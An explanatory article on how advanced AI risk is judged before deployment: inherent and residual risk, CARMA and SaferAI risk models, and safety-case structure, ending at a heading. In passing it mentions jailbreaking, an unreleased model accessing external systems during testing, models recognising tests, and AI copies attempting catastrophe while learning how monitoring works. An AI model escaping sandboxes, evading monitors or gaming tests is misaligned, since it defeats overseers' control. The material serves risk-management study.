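# Safety cases, risk cases and pre-deployment risk assessment for advanced AI

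## What are the three questions, and what do inherent and residual risk mean?

Pre-deployment risk assessments, safety cases and risk cases are three ways of judging how dangerous an advanced AI system is before deployment. A pre-deployment risk assessment estimates the harm the system could do, mainly assuming no safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe for a given use in a given setting. "Risk case" has no settled meaning, but here it means an argument that the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable. Much of the vocabulary comes from safety engineering in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that the application of safety engineering to the most capable AI systems is still limited.

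Suppose a company has built an AI agent that finds security flaws in software. The agent is a language model with tools that let it carry out long tasks by itself. Customers point it at their own code. It reads the code, looks for a weakness, writes a program to exploit it and runs that program to check that the flaw is real. An attacker who wanted to lock up a hospital's records and demand a ransom could use all of these steps. The company therefore plans to check customers' identities, filter their requests, confine the agent to a sealed test network, and have staff watch for odd sessions and cut them off.

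A risk assessment addresses the first question, what the agent could do for that attacker if the company had put none of these safeguards in place. A safety case addresses the second, whether the agent is safe to sell to the customers the company has in mind. A risk case addresses the third, whether the remaining chance of an attack on a hospital is acceptable with every safeguard running. The questions sound alike, and Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that many in the field seem to treat writing a safety case and mapping out the ways a system could cause harm as the same exercise.

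### What risk consists of

The definition that most of this literature goes back to is more than forty years old. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, whose main examples came from nuclear power, broke risk into three parts: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each possible course of events is a scenario s, with a probability p and an amount of damage x, and the risk is the whole list:

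R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

One row of the agent's list might describe a criminal who hires the agent under a stolen identity and uses it to break into a hospital's network, along with the probability of that happening and the treatment that patients would lose. Another might describe an honest customer's job that goes wrong and brings down a stranger's server. Nobody can list every scenario, so Kaplan and Garrick add a row for those no one has thought of, and estimate its probability from the evidence that none has happened yet. For a new AI agent that evidence is limited, because the agent has hardly any history.

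People often define risk as probability times consequence. Kaplan and Garrick think this is misleading because a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance can get the same score. They keep probability and consequence separate, and draw a curve that shows the probability of at least that much damage for each level of damage.

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Writers on AI sometimes use "hazard" more broadly. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) gives the example of a language model whose text carries biases that hurt some groups more than others.

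A hazard is a source of possible damage, while risk also includes the likelihood that the damage occurs. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of the ocean, which is the same hazard to someone in a rowboat and to a passenger on a liner, though the risk is much greater in the rowboat. In their notation, a hazard is the list of scenarios and damages without the probabilities. The agent's skill at exploiting software flaws is a hazard, so a high score on a hacking test does not by itself measure risk. Touzet and colleagues treat such scores as inputs to a risk estimate, because the scores leave out who would attack, which target they would choose and how they would use the skill to cause harm.

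A control is any measure that makes harm less likely or less severe. The identity checks, the filter, the sealed network and the staff keeping watch are controls, and so is any training that makes the agent refuse suspicious requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the word more narrowly, to mean monitoring a finished system and intervening where needed, which would cover the staff but not the identity checks.

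### Inherent and residual risk

Inherent risk is the likelihood and severity of harm before accounting for any controls. Residual risk is the likelihood and severity that remain with the controls in place. ISO/IEC and the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency, define residual risk in almost the same way. As *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) points out, the NIST framework also stresses that residual risk falls on users and affected communities as well as on the organisation that deploys the system. For example, the hospital's patients bear some of the agent's residual risk even though they bought nothing from the company.

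Kaplan and Garrick relate risk to hazard and safeguards with a symbolic equation, risk = hazard / safeguards. Adding safeguards makes the risk smaller but never zero. Taken literally, the equation also shows why inherent risk is awkward to define, since having no safeguards means dividing by zero. The agent will always face some obstacles, such as the hospital's passwords and backups and the police who pursue extortionists. Anyone estimating inherent risk therefore has to say which obstacles they assume are absent.

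NIST's glossary entry *Inherent Risk* gives one answer, borrowing its wording from a business risk framework. It defines inherent risk as the risk to an entity without "any direct or focused actions by management" to change its severity. Under this definition, the agent's inherent risk is the risk without the company's own measures but with the hospital's passwords still in place.

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed procedure for deciding whether an AI system may operate, defines inherent risk as the potential for harm under the system's intended authority and exposure, before any credit for "deployment controls". It counts only mechanisms outside the model's own judgement as deployment controls. A trained habit of refusing is therefore not a control, and its benefit is already included in the inherent risk. Under the wider definition of a control, an assessor would have to remove the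 refusals as well, and the two definitions could give very different results for an agent that refuses most attackers. Inherent risk in *R-BED* also covers potential consequences without their likelihood, which makes it closer to what Kaplan and Garrick call a hazard. An assessment that reports "inherent risk" without stating what it removed is hard to compare with any other.

Srivastava makes a good case for recording inherent risk separately. A strong control lowers the residual risk but doesn't change the inherent classification, so the company cannot reclassify a dangerous agent as harmless just because it has added a filter.

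Many AI developers increasingly use a different quantity, marginal risk, which is the difference between the risk with their system and the risk in some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that the baseline can be human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model or a competitor's model. If a rival's agent already helps criminals break into hospitals, a company can truthfully report a low marginal risk for an agent whose inherent risk is high. When each developer compares its system with the last release, the total risk can rise without any report showing it.

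A risk threshold, a stated level of risk above which a system may not be developed or used, can also depend on this kind of comparison. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer whose "critical" threshold depends on whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of the developer's threat scenarios. If a model reaches that threshold and the developer cannot mitigate the danger, development stops. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers most often base their thresholds on capabilities, as a stand-in for risk.

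### The model and what surrounds it

These quantities all depend on more than the language model. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* distinguishes an AI model, a program that turns inputs into outputs, from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components such as an interface or a content filter. Srivastava goes further and treats any deployment decision as a decision about a configured system, which includes the model, its prompts, tools, permissions, data, workflow and controls, and the circumstances in which it runs.

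The agent illustrates the difference, because the model is the same in all four of these arrangements. By itself, the model can write an attack program, but somebody else must run it. With a command line and an open network connection, it can run the program, read the error message and try again. In the sealed network, it can reach only test machines. If the company instead published the model's parameters for anyone to download, strangers would run the model on their own computers, without the identity checks or the staff watching it.

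In August 2026, OpenAI tightened network access, permissions and sandboxing (the isolation of a program from other systems) after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). These changes were all to the model's surroundings, so an assessment of the model alone would have given the same result before and after them.

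Drawing the boundary is harder in practice than in the example. One customer connects the agent to its own database, while another builds a product on it and sells that product to others. Ziosi and colleagues report that there is no standard method for listing such dependencies or deciding who is responsible for which part. Touzet and colleagues stress that safety is a property of the whole system and that failures often come from the way its parts interact, so assessing each component separately and adding up the results does not solve the problem.

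### Estimates, arguments and decisions

An estimate is a quantity together with its uncertainty. Kaplan and Garrick explain the uncertainty with a thought experiment in which someone releases the agent many times in the same circumstances and counts how often an attack on a hospital follows. That count would give a frequency, which is a fact about the world. Nobody has the count, so the analyst assigns probabilities to the values the frequency might take, and the single risk curve becomes a family of curves. The analyst can then state, with a given level of confidence, that damage of a certain size or worse happens no more often than a certain rate.

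Such an estimate depends on what the analyst knows. Kaplan and Garrick describe a man in Los Angeles who didn't know there was a rattlesnake in his mailbox and would have said it was safe to reach in for his letters. They argue that two rational analysts with identical evidence should arrive at the same estimate. But a company that never tested its agent's hacking skill could honestly report a low risk.

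An argument leads from premises to a conclusion. The company might reason that the agent can reach only the sealed network, that the network contains no outsider's machine, and that the agent therefore cannot attack an outsider. This argument contains no quantities. It holds if its premises are true and nothing is missing between them and the conclusion, and it fails if someone has left a connection to the internet open. According to Touzet and colleagues, someone building a risk model tries to set out the paths to harm in detail, while someone writing a safety case looks for the minimum evidence that credibly supports the claim of safety. That evidence can include estimates, tests, or a mathematical proof that software meets its specification. Tests and proofs need not map out any particular path to harm.

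Deciding means that someone accepts the risk or refuses it. ISO/IEC separate risk analysis, which identifies hazards and estimates the risk, from risk evaluation, which determines whether the risk exceeds what is tolerable. If it does, the designers reduce it and assess the system again. Safety engineers also want to name who makes the decision. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes the practice in safety-critical industries, where a "risk owner" either accepts the remaining risk or commits more resources to reducing it. Srivastava would have companies keep separate records of the test result, what the evidence supports and the decision, so that a passed test never becomes permission to deploy without an explicit decision.

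The decision also requires information that no risk estimate contains. Kaplan and Garrick write that no risk is acceptable when considered in isolation, because a rational person takes on a risk only for some benefit. It counts in the agent's favour if hospitals can use it to find and repair their own weaknesses before criminals find them. But if an older tool would do the same with less danger, the agent's risk is unacceptable, however small. Article 9(5) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to ensure that residual risk is judged acceptable, but *Acceptable Misalignment* observes that the provision does not fully determine the principles for judging it.

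### Why one answer does not settle the others

Even if the assessment shows that the agent could guide an unskilled criminal through an entire attack, the agent may still be safe for a few of the company's own engineers to use on a machine with no network connection. If the assessment instead shows that the agent is too clumsy to help any attacker, the agent could still wipe a customer's database during an ordinary job. An assessment of misuse would miss that, so Srivastava separates misuse from technical failure, and both from a third route to harm, in which the system does exactly what its designers intended.

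Even a convincing safety case holds only for the use and setting its author described. If a thief copies the model's parameters, the sealed network no longer contains the model, so a reader who wants to know how bad the theft would be has to look at the inherent risk.

A weak agent with few controls and a highly capable agent with many can have the same acceptable level of residual risk. If the controls fail, the weak agent still poses little risk, but the owner of the capable one immediately faces its full inherent risk.

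Of the three questions, those about safety and acceptable residual risk are the most similar. ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, use "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms, and warn that the public wrongly takes "safe" to mean protected from every hazard. By that definition, a safe agent is one whose residual risk is acceptable. The two questions still require different work, because the company can argue for safety from the design of the sealed network without estimating the remaining risk, but judging that risk acceptable requires some statement of how large it is.

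| Approach | Question | Output | What it takes as given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment risk assessment | How much harm could the system do before anyone credits a control? | An estimate of inherent risk, with its uncertainty | The configuration, the list of scenarios, and which obstacles stay in place |
| Safety case | Is the system safe for this use in this setting? | An argument with supporting evidence | A meaning of "safe", the use and the setting |
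| Risk case | Is the residual risk acceptable? | An argument that weighs the residual risk against a standard of acceptability | An estimate of the residual risk, and a threshold or other standard |

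## How is the inherent risk of an AI system estimated?

To estimate the agent's inherent risk, an assessor has to fill in Kaplan and Garrick's list of scenarios, probabilities and damages before anyone has used the agent. Nuclear engineers already do this for reactors. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which estimated the chance of a catastrophic failure by breaking it into smaller events. Probabilistic risk assessment, as this approach is called, assumes that people can list most of the ways a machine might fail. That is reasonable for a reactor, whose pumps and valves have known failure rates, but a language model has no separable parts of that kind, and its users can put it to almost any purpose.

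The Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a nonprofit project, and SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, have each adapted the approach. CARMA rates many hazards on rough scales, while SaferAI models a few scenarios in detail and expresses the result in money.

### Scanning the system

The CARMA framework comes from Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. Assessors first choose one of eleven levels of depth and a time frame, such as one year or five. They then go through the system under four headings:

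- Capabilities are what the system can do. The agent can find flaws in software and plan a long task.
- Domain knowledge is what it knows that could be dangerous, such as how hospital record systems work.
- Affordances are the inputs, tools and surroundings that let it act, such as a command line.
- Impact domains are where the harm would fall, such as people's health or public infrastructure.

For each item, the assessors hold everything else fixed and imagine this one at its highest plausible level. For example, they might imagine an equally skilled agent with an unrestricted internet connection and ask what new harm becomes possible. They also consider harm from both competence and incompetence. The agent could skilfully break into a hospital's computer systems at a criminal's request, or it could wipe a customer's database because it misread an instruction. In deeper assessments, they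 also examine pairs of items, since knowledge of hospital software matters much more in an agent that can reach a hospital's systems.

Wisakanto and colleagues favour breadth over precision in the scan, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

### From a pathway to a risk level

Next, the assessors trace how a hazard turns into harm. Suppose an extortionist buys access to the agent and uses it to attack a hospital. The agent finds a flaw in the records software and writes a program to exploit it, and the extortionist encrypts the records. Several hospitals use the same software, so the flaw exposes them all. Doctors can't see what drugs their patients are taking, and some patients die. Wisakanto and colleagues use the term "propagation operators" for mechanisms that spread or enlarge the harm, such as the shared software. Assessors can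 build the pathway forwards from the agent's skill or backwards from the deaths, and doing both helps them notice missing steps.

They then break the pathway's probability into steps. In its simplest form:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

The vertical bar means "given that". Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened, so it is valid to multiply them.

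The severity scale has six levels, and the likelihood scale has nine. A table combines them into a risk level from 0 to 9:

| Likelihood within the time frame | 1: Marginal (1+ deaths) | 2: Tragic (20+) | 3: Severe (700+) | 4: Devastating (40,000+) | 5: Extreme (3.5 million+) | 6: Globally catastrophic (500 million+) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8: 1 in 10 or more | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 7: 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
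| 6: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 5: 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 4: 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 3: 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 2: 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 1: 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 0: less than 1 in 1 trillion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

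Severity can also be measured in money, job losses, environmental damage or political upheaval, so a scenario can reach level 3 through $7 billion of damage without any deaths. The steps between levels grow because Wisakanto and colleagues multiply by successive Fibonacci numbers (21, 34, 55, 89, 144) to reflect how harm can cascade through society. The likelihood scale has no level for odds between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion. In the first three severity levels, a death is equivalent to $10 million. At that rate, level 4 would start at $400 billion, but the published figure is $40 billion.

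Now take the extortionist through the scales, with invented numbers. The time frame is one year. The assessor removes all of the company's safeguards but leaves the hospitals' own defences in place. There is an 80% chance that the agent can carry out such an attack and, if it can, a 30% chance that someone uses it for one. Multiplying these gives 24%. The last step depends on which harm the assessor has in mind:

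| Harm | Severity | Chance given misuse | Overall chance | Likelihood | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital turns ambulances away and a patient dies | 1 | 30% | 7.2% | 7 | 4 |
| The attack hits several hospitals and 20 patients die | 2 | 2% | 0.48% | 6 | 4 |
| The program spreads across the country's hospitals and does $7 billion of damage | 3 | 0.5% | 0.12% | 6 | 5 |

The assessor reports the maximum, 5, even though that outcome is the least likely of the three. Wisakanto and colleagues use the maximum because an average would let many mild scenarios dilute a severe one. When a team does the assessment, members first estimate separately, then compare their reasoning where their estimates differ widely, and finally keep the highest estimate that still stands after the discussion.

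The example also shows how coarse the result is. If the assessor had put the last figure at 0.4% instead of 0.5%, a difference too small for anyone to judge reliably, the overall chance would have fallen just below 1 in 1,000 and the risk level would have dropped to 4.

The maximum also does not reflect the number of scenarios. Ten independent routes to the nationwide attack, each with a 0.12% chance, would together have a chance of about 1.2%, which is a risk level of 6, but the report card would still show a 5. And a 1-in-100 chance of 700 deaths gets the same level as a 1-in-100-million chance of 500 million deaths, so the final number does not distinguish a rare catastrophe from a more frequent disaster, as Kaplan and Garrick warned. A second output helps with both problems by counting the scenarios in each cell of the table, but anyone who reads only the headline number will miss this.

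The framework is still new. *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, CARMA's summary of the method, describes the accompanying workbook as an alpha version from November 2024.

### Scenario building and estimation

Touzet and colleagues, who work mainly at SaferAI, define risk modelling as scenario building combined with risk estimation. A scenario sets out, in causal order, the initial event, the conditions needed for it to lead to harm, the barriers that might prevent the harm, and the harm itself. Estimation assigns the scenario a likelihood and a severity. They argue that analysts need both, because those who estimate without scenarios tend to measure whatever is easy to measure, and weighing a risk against a benefit requires estimates.

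A fault tree works backwards from the harm to its possible causes. For a criminal to encrypt a hospital's records with the agent, the criminal must have the agent, the agent must be able to write a working attack, and the hospital must have left a flaw unrepaired. The criminal can get the agent by buying access or stealing the model. Engineers look for the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the harm. Here there are two, one for each way of getting the agent. Both require the unrepaired flaw, so repairing it blocks both.

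An event tree instead starts with an event and works forward to its possible outcomes. Suppose the agent has already broken into one hospital computer. There is a 50% chance that staff don't notice in time and, if so, a 40% chance that the backups are lost too. The chance that the hospital loses its records is therefore 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%.

Both kinds of tree can give the wrong probability when the steps share a cause. Suppose there is an even chance that the agent is highly skilled. If it is, it has a 90% chance of writing a working attack and a 90% chance of hiding it from the hospital. If it isn't, both chances are 10%. Each step succeeds 50% of the time overall, so treating them as independent gives a 25% chance that both succeed. The correct figure is 41%, because an agent that is good at one is usually good at the other. A Bayesian network can represent this dependence. It is a diagram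 of events in which arrows show which events affect the probability of which others. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume independence, and think this is rarely justified.

When there are no records to estimate the probabilities from, analysts ask experts. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) have experts estimate alone, discuss their answers as a group, and then estimate again. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. For the agent, analysts might ask how likely a criminal gang would be to break into a hospital's network if the agent could reliably solve a certain hacking exercise but nothing harder.

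Monte Carlo simulation combines the experts' answers. A computer draws a value for each uncertain quantity from the range the experts gave, calculates the damage, and repeats this thousands of times. If damage from the agent exceeds $1 billion in 5% of the runs, the estimated chance of such damage is 5%. The result reflects the experts' uncertainty, as well as any mistakes in their answers.

### A worked model of cyber misuse

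SaferAI has used all of this in a published model of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and attack. They range from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to states stealing secrets, and include ransomware attacks on small and large companies. The expected damage per year in each scenario is the product of four factors:

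annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

Because these factors multiply, small increases in each can greatly increase the total damage. Suppose 100 gangs each attack ten hospitals a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success does $2 million of damage. The total is $100 million a year. If AI raises the number of gangs by 20%, the attacks per gang by 50%, the success rate to 8% and the damage per success to $2.5 million, the total rises to $360 million, although no factor has doubled.

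Murray and colleagues estimated the chance that an attack would succeed by dividing it into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. In their model, the attacker has to succeed at every step. The researchers first estimated all the factors for a world with little or no AI, using police and government reports, security companies' data and past cases. They had a specialist review each scenario.

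Murray and colleagues then had to link a model's test scores to these factors. They considered two dozen cyber benchmarks and kept two. Cybench consists of 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench of 40 real flaws from programs that pay people to find them. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how the factors in one scenario, ransomware against small companies, would change if attackers had a model that could solve exercises up to a given difficulty. The researchers also used language models to simulate experts, so that they could make estimates at scale.

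In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated damage was higher with the best AI of the time than without AI. It was significantly higher again with an imagined AI that could reliably do every task in the benchmarks. None of the four factors dominated across the scenarios, and AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. It helped most with getting into a system, running malicious code and doing the final damage.

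Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. I'd be inclined to agree on the evidence they give.

Human experts gave estimates for only one scenario. Several of the attacks depend on social engineering (tricking people into giving access), which neither benchmark tests. The language models' estimates of extra damage tended to be lower than the human experts', and the gap widened as the tasks got harder.

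### What does "without controls" mean?

Wisakanto and colleagues describe their framework as answering the question "how inherently risky is this system?" But the log in which assessors describe the system includes any "implemented or assumed guardrails". Wisakanto and colleagues also suggest using the results of attack tests as evidence for a step in a pathway, and give the example of testers who get past a safety filter 30% of the time. An assessor who uses that figure is counting on the filter to stop the other 70% of attempts, so the resulting risk level is residual, even though it appears on the same scale and report card as an inherent one. The level is inherent only if the assessor leaves out the safeguards at every step.

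An assessor can easily leave out a filter, because it is a separate program, but refusal training changes the model itself. Srivastava treats refusal training as part of the model. One argument for this is that the company sells an agent that refuses some requests, so an assessor who removes the refusals is testing something no customer will receive. However, attackers don't have to use the agent as sold. In their cyber study, Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have complete access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, which means that refusals do not reduce the risk. The attackers have either got around the AI's safeguards or modified a model whose parameters anyone can download.

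For misuse, it seems better to estimate inherent risk without the model's refusal training, because refusals can fail just as a filter can. *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* includes "jailbreaking", or tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions, among the events that could start a pathway to harm. Removing training makes less sense for accidents, because much of what keeps an agent from wiping a database is the same training that makes it follow instructions. Without that training, there would be no product to assess. An assessor can avoid some confusion by giving two estimates for misuse, one with refusals and one without.

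The choice of baseline causes a different problem. Suppose attacks on hospitals would cost $100 million a year without AI, $300 million with the agents that rival companies already sell, and $320 million once this company's agent is also on sale. AI as a whole adds $220 million, and this agent adds $20 million. Murray and colleagues use a world with little or no AI as their baseline and assume that all the attackers in a scenario make full use of AI, so their models estimate something like the $220 million. A government can use that figure to decide how worried to be about AI and cybercrime, but the company can't use it to work out what difference its own release would make.

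The CARMA formula does not subtract harm that would have happened without the agent being assessed. If a criminal uses the agent to attack a hospital, the attack counts in full, even if the criminal would otherwise have used a rival developer's agent. The result is therefore closer to inherent risk than to marginal risk.

A baseline without AI is also becoming harder to observe. Murray and colleagues took most of their figures from the two or three years before their study, when they thought attackers made little use of AI. Even that period was not a clean baseline, since GPT-4o could already solve 12.5% of the Cybench exercises in May 2024. Jackson and colleagues expect that records of attacks without AI will become scarcer, and that researchers may eventually have to recruit people and compare how they perform with and without AI. Murray and colleagues point out in their methodology paper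 that there is no such baseline for loss of control, where an AI system escapes human direction.

### Objections and replies

Failing a capability test doesn't prove that a system lacks the capability. If an agent doesn't break into a test network, the testers may have given it poor instructions or too little time. Wisakanto and colleagues expect testers to elicit less than a system's full ability more often than not. A test result is therefore a lower bound on the agent's ability, and a risk estimate that treats it as the true ability will be too low. Participants in the 22-expert workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* were also concerned that models may recognise when they are being tested.

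Both methods try to allow for this. CARMA's assessors consider the highest plausible level of each capability, and SaferAI's experts estimate what would happen with models better than any that exist. Both approaches are sensible, but they replace a measurement with a judgement about how far the system's capabilities might exceed its test scores.

High scores, by contrast, can overstate how much a model would help people in practice. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which applies SaferAI's steps to biological risk, lists a 2026 model that scores about 52% on a virology test, against an expert baseline of about 22%. Yet it describes the model's effect on people's ability to do biological work as only "modest". Trials that measure such effects directly are the most relevant evidence the paper lists, but developers have no standard way of running them.

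A second objection is that there are hardly any failures to learn from. An insurer can check a flood model against a century of floods, but the catastrophes that concern AI assessors haven't happened. Wisakanto and colleagues reply that they use wide bands instead of precise probabilities for this reason. Murray and colleagues add that a number, unlike a phrase such as "significantly higher", can be shown to be wrong. If a model predicts ten times as much cybercrime damage and the yearly totals barely move, the modellers will have to explain the difference.

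That works better for cybercrime than for rare catastrophes. For those, Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a model separately and seeing how much the result changes when the inputs change. The second check shows which guesses matter most, but not whether the model is right about the world. Murray and colleagues also tested whether their process would catch errors. They secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a reviewer, who objected to all three. This suggests that the review was more than a formality, though one reviewer is a very small sample.

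Experts also disagree. In the cyber study, their estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage varied much more than their estimates of the chance of success, and the spread grew as the tasks got harder. CARMA keeps the highest well-supported estimate, which is cautious but hides the disagreement. SaferAI includes every expert's range in the final distribution, so readers can see how wide it is. Language models used in place of experts gave more certain estimates than the humans did, especially about more capable AI. That certainty is not a reason to trust them more, and Jackson and colleagues see circularity in using language models to judge the danger of language models.

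The hardest objection to answer is that assessors can't estimate the risk from pathways they haven't thought of. Murray and colleagues began with 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and attack, and modelled nine scenarios. They had good reasons for their selection, such as how common an attack had been, but a new kind of attack has no history. CARMA's scan is meant to catch more of the overlooked pathways, but Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that it can't deal fully with unknown unknowns.

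Adding more detail to a risk model doesn't necessarily improve the estimate. Smaller steps are easier to estimate one by one, but the experts may each picture a different attack, and their answers may not fit together. The number of possible links between steps also grows quickly, from 10 pairs among five steps to 45 among ten. Many workshop participants doubted that the available data could support very detailed models.

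As of September 2026, there was no agreement on the best method. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it. Jackson and colleagues favour using several models built on different assumptions, as climate scientists do. Two models might give very different estimates of the annual damage from the agent but both show that identity checks would prevent more of it than a better filter, and the company could act on that result. It would not be enough for a regulator who needs to know whether the risk is below a fixed limit. Jackson and colleagues warn that many current estimates may be lower bounds because every model leaves out some scenarios, and a lower bound cannot show that the risk is below the limit.

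## How does a safety case argue that a system is safe?

A company that can't show its total risk is below a limit by adding up the risks from different scenarios can still argue for safety with a safety case. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes a widely cited definition from UK Defence Standard 00-56, under which the argument must justify that the system is "acceptably safe" for its specific use and setting.

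The UK nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Regulators began to set goals and require each operator to explain how it met them, instead of checking compliance with detailed rules. Offshore oil companies and railways followed after fatal accidents in the late 1980s. The reasons for this approach, which also apply to AI, were that a company knows its technology better than its regulator does and that fixed rules fall behind in a fast-changing industry.

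Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts. For the agent that finds security flaws, they might look like this:

- The objective defines "safe enough". In an example from Buhl and colleagues, the chance that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths must be below one in ten million per year.
- The scope describes the system, its users and the period covered. The company might cover one version of the agent, running in the sealed network for customers with checked identities, for one year.
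- The arguments connect the evidence to the objective. One might be that the agent can't harm outsiders because it can't reach their computers.
- The evidence consists of facts that a reader can check, such as a report by security testers who tried to get out of the sealed network.

A safety case's objective has to be an outcome. Using the best available tests doesn't qualify, because a dangerous agent might pass them. Readers should also presume that the system is unsafe until the developer's argument convinces them otherwise.

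The scope of a safety case has to allow for changes to the system. The example from Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of improvements in prompts and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps). If the system improves by more than that, the developer has to write a new case.

### Claims, sub-claims and notation

Nobody can directly test a claim as broad as "the agent poses no unacceptable cyber risk". A safety case breaks it into smaller claims until a test, a document or a proof can support each one. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) mainly uses two methods to do this.

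Decomposition divides a claim into parts. The agent poses no unacceptable cyber risk if it poses none through fraudulent emails, none through ransomware, and so on. This works only if the list is complete. Substitution replaces a hard-to-test claim with a similar one that is easier to test. For example, the company might replace "the agent can't find flaws in hospital software" with "the agent fails these forty exercises". This works only if failing the exercises is good evidence that the agent can't find flaws in hospital software. Goemans and colleagues write such conditions into the case as side-claims. If a side-claim fails, the conclusion can be false even when every main claim is true.

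Engineers usually draw the structure as a diagram. Goemans and colleagues use a notation with three basic elements, claims, arguments and evidence. Clymer and other AI researchers use goal structuring notation, which has six. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines them:

| Element | Shape | Purpose | Example for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | States a claim | The agent cannot reach any computer outside the test network |
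| Strategy | Parallelogram | Explains how smaller claims support a larger one | Argument over every connection out of the network |
| Solution | Circle | Refers to evidence | Security testers' report |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | Gives background or defines terms | List of machines in the test network |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | Makes a statement without support, on purpose | Staff do not plug their own devices into the network |
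| Justification | Oval marked "J" | Explains why the author chose a claim or strategy | The network has no wireless access, so cables are the only way out |

Solid arrows run from each claim to whatever supports it, and hollow arrows run to its context. The arrows must not form a loop, because then a claim would support itself. An assumption applies to everything below the point where the author attaches it, so a false one near the top can undermine most of the argument.

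SCSC stress that drawing an argument as a diagram in the notation doesn't establish that the argument is true. The notation helps readers find the exact step they disagree with. SCSC recommend that reviewers argue against the case as well as check it.

### Building a case in six steps

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, propose a procedure for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe, by which they mean something like billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Applied to the agent, it has these steps:

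1. Define the system and the decision. The system includes every copy of the agent, the software around it and the staff who watch it. The decision might be whether to sell access to 500 customers for a year.
2. Specify the unacceptable outcomes. "No catastrophe" is too vague, so the company lists events such as an attack that shuts down hospitals across a region.
3. Justify the assumptions about the setting. These are claims that don't depend on how the agent behaves, such as that thieves can't steal the model's parameters. Outside security testers could try to steal them.
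4. Divide the system into subsystems. One might consist of a single copy of the agent and the program that monitors it.
5. Assess the risk from each subsystem acting alone.
6. Assess the risk from subsystems acting together.

The fifth step is complicated because thousands of copies may be running. If each of n copies had an independent chance p of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Clymer and colleagues reject this formula because a company that catches one copy in the attempt will respond. In their simplest example, it shuts down every copy until reviewers approve the safety case again. A catastrophe then happens only if some attempt succeeds before the company catches one. If the copies keep trying and each attempt is independent, the chance is:

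P(success before capture) = P(succeeds) / [P(succeeds) + P(caught)]

Suppose 1% of attempts succeed, the company catches 9%, and the rest fail unnoticed. If the attempts continue, the chance that one succeeds before the company catches one is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. The true figure could be higher, because a copy that fails unnoticed may learn how the monitoring works. Clymer and colleagues suggest giving the AI some practice attempts in testing before measuring its success rate.

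In the sixth step, the company looks for harm that copies could cause together but not alone. They might all attack at once, before staff can react. A malicious instruction might also spread from one copy to the next. Testing a thousand agents together is difficult, so Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring how performance changes as the number of agents grows.

### Four kinds of argument

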